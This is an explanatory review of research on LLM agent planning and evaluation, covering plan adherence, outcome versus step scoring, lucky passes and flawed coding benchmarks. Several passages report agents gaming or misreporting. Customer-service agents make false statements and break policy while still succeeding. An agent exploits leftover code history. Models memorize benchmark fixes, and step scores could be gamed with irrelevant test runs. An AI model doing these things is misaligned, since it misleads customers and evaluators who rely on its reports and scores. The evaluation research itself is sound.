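*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, October 2026) provides the clearest evidence that better plans raise success, from an experiment that changed only the planner. Its system converts a list of tools into PDDL, a formal planning notation, with each tool's required inputs as preconditions and its outputs as effects. A language model turns the user's request into goals, and a search program finds the shortest sequence of tools that reaches them. The language model then chooses the inputs for each call, and a checker blocks any call whose preconditions do not hold.

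Suppose a user wants Monday's weather in Paris and Nice, and Tuesday's in Nice. The search program plans five calls: one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. It records only that coordinates are available, not which city they belong to, because nobody knows the values before the tools return them. During the run, the language model adds a lookup for Nice and another for the second date, making seven calls. The model can add supporting calls like these, but it cannot drop or reorder the forecasts.

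For comparison, the researchers replaced the search program with a language model that received the same goals, actions and starting facts. With two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B, search scored 4.4 to 16.8 points higher on every measure. Some of this lead came from invalid plans. With gpt-oss-20b, 23% of the turns the model planned ended because its plan still broke the rules after one chance to correct it.

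Plan validity does not explain all of search's lead. On tasks where the model's plans were always valid, search still led by 9.8 points (95% interval 5.1 to 14.4). These plans passed the formal check, but some contained extra or badly ordered steps that changed the device's state. Shrestha and colleagues call this comparison descriptive because tasks on which a model never writes an invalid plan are not a random sample.

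With GPT-5 mini, the benefit of search shrank to between −0.1 and 4.8 points. This model's plans were invalid in only 4% of turns, so search had less to correct. Computed plans also need an accurate description of the tools. On ToolSandbox, the researchers wrote some of the rules by hand, such as that sending a message requires phone service. Adding those rules to the prompt of an ordinary gpt-oss-20b agent raised its score on the tasks that depend on them from 62.8% to 79.6%, about halfway to the full system's 98.4%. Part of the benefit therefore came from better information about the tools.

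### Highly rated plans that did no better

In a September 2026 study, Oota and colleagues found little connection between how good a plan looked and whether the agent succeeded. One reason they offer is that agents don't always do what their plans say. When the plan is only text in the prompt, the model may respond to the latest result instead of following the plan. In one run, the agent skipped two of its planned steps and continued with later ones. How far agents depart from their plans is uncertain, because two people checking the same runs agreed only weakly on whether the agent had followed its plan (κ = 0.35).

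To close the gap, the researchers built the plan into the software that runs the agent. They wrote four executors:

- **Predefined:** carries out a fixed list of steps.
- **Sequential:** revises the remaining steps after each result.
- **Hierarchical:** hands subgoals to separate workers.
- **Search:** tries several plans and keeps the run that looks best.

A language model, Gemma-4-26B, rated the plans from 0 to 3. The table gives the results on ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores.

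| How the agent used its plan | DeepSeek-V4: rating | DeepSeek-V4: success | Qwen3.6-35B: rating | Qwen3.6-35B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 2.84 | 48% | 2.76 | 54% |
| Predefined | 2.75 | 55% | 2.44 | 56% |
| Sequential | 2.84 | 64% | 2.66 | 68% |
| Hierarchical | 2.72 | 85% | 2.82 | 74% |
| Search | 2.53 | 91% | 1.94 | 79% |

The search executor had the lowest-rated plans and the highest success with both models, but the comparison is unfair because this executor gets several attempts at each task. Results for single tasks within each arrangement are better evidence. In those results, the correlation between a plan's rating and success never exceeded 0.181 in absolute value, so the ratings accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success (0.181² ≈ 0.033).

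This result is only weak evidence that good plans don't matter. Most of the average ratings were close to the top of the scale, and a judge that rates nearly every plan highly cannot separate the plans that will work from those that won't. The judge was also a fairly small model. The result does show that a developer could not have used these ratings to predict which runs would succeed.

Whether an agent follows its plan seems to affect success more than how highly the plan is rated. DeepSeek-V4's plans had the same average rating whether they were included as text in the prompt or carried out by the sequential executor, but success was 16 points higher with the executor, which could also revise the plan. Across four benchmarks and three models, adding a written plan to the prompt changed success by between −2.4 and +4.4 points. The predefined executor did better than a plan in the prompt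 in 9 of the 12 combinations of benchmark and model. But on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, it lowered DeepSeek-V4's success from 47% to 37%. An agent that sticks to a fixed plan cannot adjust when a page differs from what it expected.

### Plans that change the first step and little else

Agents do follow some instructions in a plan very closely. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) studied tasks in which an agent had two useful pieces of information, A and B, to look up in either order. It compared pairs of plans that differed only in which one came first. In 96 retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first in 90.9% of runs when the plan put A first, and in 0.3% when the plan put B first.

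Without any plan, the agent chose A first 84.9% of the time. An evaluator who only removed the A-first plan would see a change of 6 points and might conclude that plans have little effect on the agent. Switching to the B-first plan changes the rate by about 91 points. Li and colleagues call this mistake the default trap, because the plan happened to match what the agent would have done anyway. The default can depend on something as trivial as the order of records. In a separate test without a plan, reversing the order in which the customer's account listed its records cut Luna's A-first choices from 96.7% to zero.

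The researchers then let three models finish 40 tasks, for a total of 1,080 runs. On retail and airline tasks, switching the priority moved the first lookup by 82 to 100 points, but having a plan changed the success rate by only −6.7 to +5.1 points. All the 95% intervals included or touched zero, and they were too wide to rule out useful gains or real harm. On 12 other tasks, in applications such as email and travel booking, the changes ranged from −19.4 to +8.3 points. The largest loss was for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which succeeded in every run without a plan and in 80.6% with one of the plans.

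Neither plan in a pair was meant to be better, so the experiment does not test whether correcting a bad plan helps. After looking up the first item, the agent could still look up the second, and neither lookup changed the customer's account. The flight-first agent, by contrast, spends money on its first purchase that it cannot get back. The order of steps should matter much more when a step is irreversible or when several steps share a budget.

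These findings are compatible with the poor plan-following that Oota and colleagues measured, because an agent can obey one clear priority immediately after reading it and still gradually stop following a ten-step list as new results arrive.

### Solving more tasks or solving them more reliably

A better plan can raise a success rate in two ways. It can let the agent solve tasks that it never solved before, or it can make success more frequent on tasks that the agent already solves sometimes. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, the May 2026 comparison of plan formats, separates the two. Suppose an agent attempts *T* tasks *R* times each, solves *A* of them at least once, and succeeds in *N* runs altogether. Then

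N / (T × R) = (A / T) × (N / (A × R))

The success rate equals the share of tasks the agent solves at least once multiplied by its consistency on those tasks. In the paper's example, an agent attempts three tasks five times each. It solves one task in two of the five runs and never solves the others, so its success rate is 1/3 × 2/5 = 2/15, or 13.3%.

The study tested plans written as numbered subgoals, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode or a short narrative. When GPT-4.1 mini both planned and acted, it succeeded at least once on 5.1% of tasks with subgoals and on the same share with narratives. Consistency was 42% with subgoals and 75% with narratives, which gives success rates of about 2.1% and 3.8%. Compared with subgoals, narratives made the agent's successes easier to repeat but did not increase the number of tasks it could solve.

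The choice of measure also changes which combination looks best. The paper highlights subgoals written by GPT-4.1 mini and carried out by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved the largest share of tasks at least once (10.7%). Its consistency was 47%, so its success rate was about 5.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash working from its own narratives solved 7.6% of tasks at least once, but its consistency was 73%, so its success rate was slightly higher, at about 5.5%.

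All of these rates are low because the study used only hard tasks. It chose 158 WebArena tasks that five models without a separate plan had failed in all 25 attempts. Agents with plans solved 45 of them at least once, and the paper credits planning with every such success. But 25 failures do not prove that a task was impossible without a plan. If agents had a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, they would still fail 25 times in a row 60% of the time (0.98²⁵). The planning configurations together made 195 attempts at each task. Even if the plans did nothing, a 2% chance per attempt would produce at least one success 98% of the time.

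Consistent success is better evidence that the plans helped, since an agent with a 2% chance of completing a task would rarely succeed in most of five runs. However, the agents with separate plans chose their actions without the randomness the study used in the original attempts, which may also have made them more consistent. New runs without plans under the same settings would show how much the plans contributed.

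### Which explanations fit both sets of results

Poor measures of plan quality could explain much of the evidence, including why grades on τ²-bench rose so much more than rewards and why ratings on ALFWorld hardly tracked success. Shrestha and colleagues used a program to compute plans from explicit rules, so they didn't need a judge to rate them, and two of their three models gained clearly from the change. But poor measurement can't explain why plans with the same average rating led to different success rates under different executors.

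If agents don't follow their plans, that would explain both this difference and the small effect of putting a plan in the prompt. In the formula, *g* and *q* are nearly equal when the agent does not follow its plan, so even a large improvement in planning adds little to task success. Shrestha and colleagues' checker, by contrast, holds the agent to the essential steps. But following the plan is not enough. The retail agents obeyed their plans' priorities and succeeded about as often as before, and the predefined executor made DeepSeek-V4 worse on WebArena.

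Limits on execution explain the 27 itineraries in PIVOT where the agent had the right value but wrote down the wrong one. They explain GPT-5 mini's results less well. If execution were the main obstacle, a stronger model should gain more from a computed plan, because it would carry out more of the plan correctly. But GPT-5 mini gained the least, probably because its own plans were already nearly as good as the computed ones.

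Most of the conflict comes from inaccurate ratings and from plans that agents do not follow, and execution errors add to it in some tasks. Planning errors do cause some failures, since correcting plans raised success in several experiments. But in the tests that came closest to changing only the plan, the gains ranged from zero to about 17 points, and many runs still failed. To separate these explanations, researchers could pair original plans with corrected ones, have people or a formal checker confirm that each correction fixes a real flaw, and run both plans with and without software that makes the agent follow them.

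## Whether to score the result or the steps that led to it

Ratings of written plans hardly predicted success on ALFWorld, so an evaluator might reasonably use only the outcome score. A step score grades what the agent did or wrote along the way, for example by comparing its actions with a reference plan.

### The case for scoring results

Someone who asks an agent to book a trip wants a flight and a hotel within the budget, and rarely cares which the agent looked up first. Results are also easier to check than reasoning. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. A program can check this by looking for the reservation in the airline's database. Judging whether the agent reasoned well takes a person or another model, and either may get it wrong.

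Agents also find valid routes that test designers did not foresee. Anthropic says developers are often tempted to check for particular tool calls in a particular order, but that such tests break too easily. It advises them to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took".

The guide's own sample tests are less strict than this advice. A sample test for a refund requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, process the refund, and send a confirmation, but it doesn't specify the order of these calls.

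### Two correct plans that score zero

A common formula for plan adherence shows what can go wrong when order counts. Xu compares the agent's actions with a reference plan, position by position. If the agent takes *T* actions and the reference plan has *M* steps, then

adherence = (positions where action and reference agree) / min(T, M)

where the comparison covers only the first min(T, M) positions. Lassiter and Bent recommend the same formula and describe adherence as the probability that the actions will complete the task. The formula does not measure that probability, as four possible runs of the trip show. The reference plan is to search for flights, search for hotels, pay for the flight and pay for the hotel. The agent compares the total costs in its reasoning, so the comparison does not count as an action.

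| Run | Actions in order | Adherence | Trip booked within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels first | Search hotels, search flights, pay hotel, pay flight | 0 of 4 (0%) | Yes |
| Extra check | Read calendar, search flights, search hotels, pay flight, pay hotel | 0 of 4 (0%) | Yes |
| Flight-first agent | Search flights, pay flight, search hotels, search hotels again | 1 of 4 (25%) | No |
| Early stop | Search flights | 1 of 1 (100%) | No |

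Both successful runs score zero, while the agent that gave up after one search gets full marks. One of the successful runs differs from the reference only because the agent read the user's calendar first, which moved every later action down a place.

*From Plan to Action* (2026) uses a more forgiving measure for coding agents, whose plan is to navigate the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The score is the largest share of these phases whose first occurrences follow the planned order. In the paper's example, the four phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. At most three of these numbers form an increasing series (1, 8 and 10, for instance), so the score is 3/4. The lower score reflects a real weakness, because the agent tried to reproduce the bug before it had properly explored the code and had to modify its reproduction script repeatedly.

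In the trip example, this measure would give the extra-check run 100% and the hotels-first run 50%. But the flight-first run would also get at least 50%, even though the agent made a costly mistake in the order of its steps. A single reference sequence cannot show that the order of searching and paying matters but the order of the two searches doesn't.

A rule can require the agent to have both prices before it makes the first payment. Both successful runs obey this rule, and the flight-first run breaks it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points to a similar idea from ordinary software testing called property-based testing, which checks for properties that should hold in every run instead of one exact output. An evaluation that uses such rules also needs to score the outcome, because the agent that stopped after one search never paid for anything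 and so broke no rule.

### Lucky passes in software repair

Outcome scores can also miss planning errors, because a run that succeeds by luck gets the same score as one with a sound plan. For example, the agent that chooses its flight first might happen to pick the cheaper one.

Sahoo and colleagues ran one scaffold, OpenHands, with eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs in which hidden tests check each fix. For each of 47 tasks, their tool AgentLens merged several passing runs into a graph of known good routes, leaving out the run being scored. A run scores high if it follows some route through the graph and moves sensibly from exploring the code to changing it and then testing the change. They classed the 122 passing runs that scored below a cut-off, 10.7% of all passing runs, as "lucky passes".

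| What happened in the lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent made repeated, disorganised attempts until one worked | 42 |
| The agent made an incomplete fix that the tests did not catch | 41 |
| The agent made a short fix and never checked it | 19 |
| The agent took a valid route that was missing from the graph | 15 |
| The agent explored at length without focus | 5 |

The 15 valid routes should not count against the agent. They show that merging several runs makes a reference more tolerant, but that some valid alternatives still fall outside it. The 41 incomplete fixes passed because of a fault in the outcome test, and a more thorough test would have failed them without anyone looking at the steps. That leaves 66 runs, or 5.8% of all passes, whose weakness is visible only in the steps. A program assigned these categories from signals such as a run's length, so the counts are approximate.

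Individual models vary widely around the average. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its runs, but 18.7% of those passes were lucky. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 87.9%, and only 0.5% of those passes were lucky. A quality score cannot replace the pass rate, because GPT-4o ranked third of the eight models for the quality of its passing runs but had the lowest pass rate, at 34.9%.

Outcome scores also don't show how many steps an agent wasted. Agents that retried blindly in lucky passes wasted 11.4 steps per instance, compared with 2.7 in the best-rated runs. Retrying may do little harm when a test takes seconds to run, but an agent with the same habit could lose a lot of money buying non-refundable tickets, because it would pay for every attempt. Since errors are common even in successful runs, Zhao and colleagues recommend that evaluators also measure how effectively agents recover.

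### Broken rules behind correct results

An agent can also leave the database in the right state after breaking a rule or misleading the customer. Cao and colleagues looked for such cases in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with three models and four attempts at each task. GPT-5 judged every conversation on six points:

- whether the agent's actions followed company policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
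- whether it had done what it claimed to have done
- whether it reported prices and other data accurately
- whether it respected the user's wishes
- whether it answered the user's questions

| Model | Retail: success | Retail: success without violations | Airline: success | Airline: success without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
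| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved at least one violation, depending on the model and the domain. The extra checks also changed a ranking, since Mistral-Large-3 completed more retail tasks than Kimi-K2-Thinking but fewer without a violation.

The judge seems to have raised few false alarms. The researchers read all 131 airline successes it flagged and confirmed 94% to 95% of them for each model. They did not report a similar check of the runs it cleared, so it may have missed violations. GPT-5 was also judging its own conversations, which might have helped its score.

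The figures give every violation equal weight, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't measure how many plans were bad. Actions that broke policy made up only 24% to 35% of each model's violations in the airline cases. Many of the others were false statements, such as invented flight details or a wrongly calculated refund. These arguably belong to the result, because what the agent tells a customer is part of the service she receives. An outcome score that checked the agent's messages as well as the database could catch them.

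However, some steps matter regardless of the result. If an agent issues a refund without verifying the customer's identity, the database may look the same as if it had verified it, and the omission will appear only in the record of the run. Scoring the steps is the only direct way to test requirements like this.

Research agents raise a similar problem because they may reach a correct answer from poor evidence. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes "surface-level skimming", in which an agent relies on the short extracts in search results without opening the pages. If an extract happens to contain the right answer, the agent gets full credit under outcome scoring, even though its method will fail on other questions.

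### When the outcome score is wrong

Outcome scores are only as reliable as the tests behind them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

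In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required code details that the description did not specify. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality beyond what was described. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed on the other two. Another 5.1% of the problems had miscellaneous flaws.

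The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 struggled with, and these are more likely than average to be flawed. Even so, the 82 problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. An agent that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, while the best reported score at the time was 80.9%. Flaws in the benchmark could therefore explain most of the top-scoring agent's failures.

A failure on this benchmark may reflect a bad test, but some models passed flawed problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks, so a pass may reflect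 memorization.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and a review by engineers counted 249. Some tests let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent review put the figure at 4.1%.

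Pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, but reviewers considered only 73% or 66% of the tasks sound, depending on the count. At least 8 to 14 percentage points of that score must therefore have come from tasks they considered broken.

Grading errors can also hide a model's ability. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results. A researcher at Anthropic found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after the test was fixed and the scaffold was replaced with a less restrictive one. Both changes may have contributed to the gain.

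Outcome tests can also reject a valid route that nobody foresaw, the same fault Anthropic finds in step scores. In a τ²-bench flight-booking task, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution, but the test marked it as a failure.

These mistakes also affect the study of failures, since a judge may attribute a failure to the agent when the test was broken. They can affect step scores too. For example, AgentLens builds its reference routes from runs that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, including any that passed with an incomplete fix.

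### The limits of step scores

Following a plan closely is different from having a good plan. Oota and colleagues instruct their judge to rate adherence to the plan from 0 to 3 and to ignore both the plan's quality and the final result. The flight-first agent would get a 3, and a developer who read that rating as a measure of planning would wrongly conclude that the agent had planned well.

Instructions for judges also differ on what counts as following a plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) counts a skipped step as a failure to follow the plan, regardless of how skipping it affects the result. Suppose an agent plans to check train times, learns from another page that no trains run that weekend, and skips the check. Under this rule, it loses marks for a sensible decision. Oota and colleagues avoid some of these cases by judging an agent against its revised plan, but only if the agent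 explicitly makes one.

Grading many steps also gives a judge many chances to be wrong, as when gpt-5-nano graded every subgoal of a web agent's plan. An outcome score needs only one verdict per run, and a program can often give it.

Another weakness of grading the written plan or stated reasoning is that agents often depart from the plans they declare. Grading the actions avoids this problem, but Cao and colleagues point out that it cannot detect an agent whose faulty reasoning led to correct actions.

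Step scores may become less reliable once developers use them in training. AgentLens, proposed as a way to select training data, labels any command that runs tests as verification. An agent trained to raise its AgentLens score could learn to run an irrelevant test before it finishes. Anthropic similarly warns against one-sided tests. Developers who test only whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything.

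Agents can also exploit outcome scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history left over from earlier attempts. Developers can check for both problems by keeping some tasks and scores out of training. If step scores rise but results on the held-out tasks do not, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the grader.

### What a report needs for a reader to diagnose failures

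A report should include repeated runs of each task and give the results task by task, because an average doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks. In the study by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 had an average success rate of 60% on airline tasks. It succeeded in all four attempts on 44% of tasks and in at least one attempt on 74%. If it had had a 60% chance on every task, those figures would have been about 13% (0.6⁴) and 97% (1 − 0.4⁴). Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and it failed about a quarter of all tasks on every attempt.

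If an agent fails a task on every attempt, that suggests a stable cause, such as a bad plan, missing knowledge or a broken test. Mixed results suggest occasional slips or luck. Anthropic advises developers to suspect the task when a frontier model never solves it in many attempts. Per-task results also show separately how many tasks an agent can solve and how consistently it solves them.

The report should also include the trajectories of both successful and failed runs. Xu recommends including each tool's inputs and outputs and the version of the environment. With these and the grading code, a reader can check whether a failed run contained a valid solution or a successful run broke a rule.

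Evaluators need to define any labels they use in writing and report agreement rates for the ones that support their conclusion. In the AgentLens study, five engineers and two language models agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.933) on whether an action was exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. This does not show that people would agree on which passes were lucky, because that label depends on a score cut-off.

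Reporting the most specific error categories also lets readers regroup them under their own definition of planning. Yu and colleagues separate system-level errors, such as a malformed tool call or a page that blocks automated access, from task-level errors, such as ending a search too soon. A reader who counts malformed calls as execution errors can move them to that category without relabelling any runs.

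Finally, the report needs at least one intervention that changes the plan, the execution or the agent's information and measures the effect, for example by rerunning the task with that change. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarts an agent from different points in a failed coding run and estimates the chance of success from each point. In 60 runs, the decisive step came a median of 27% of the way through. The agent lost the task within the first five steps in nine runs, and only at the last step in another nine. After the agent's first edit, 24 of the runs showed no explicit sign of failure, so a person reading those logs would have had little evidence to work from.

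The agent solved each task between a quarter and three quarters of the time, so the timings may not apply to tasks that it always fails. The method also requires many reruns. For 23 of the runs, the researchers used at least 32 reruns at each end of the interval in which they placed the decisive step. A team that cannot do this for every failure can do it for a random sample, which would still show how often its labels mark the right step.
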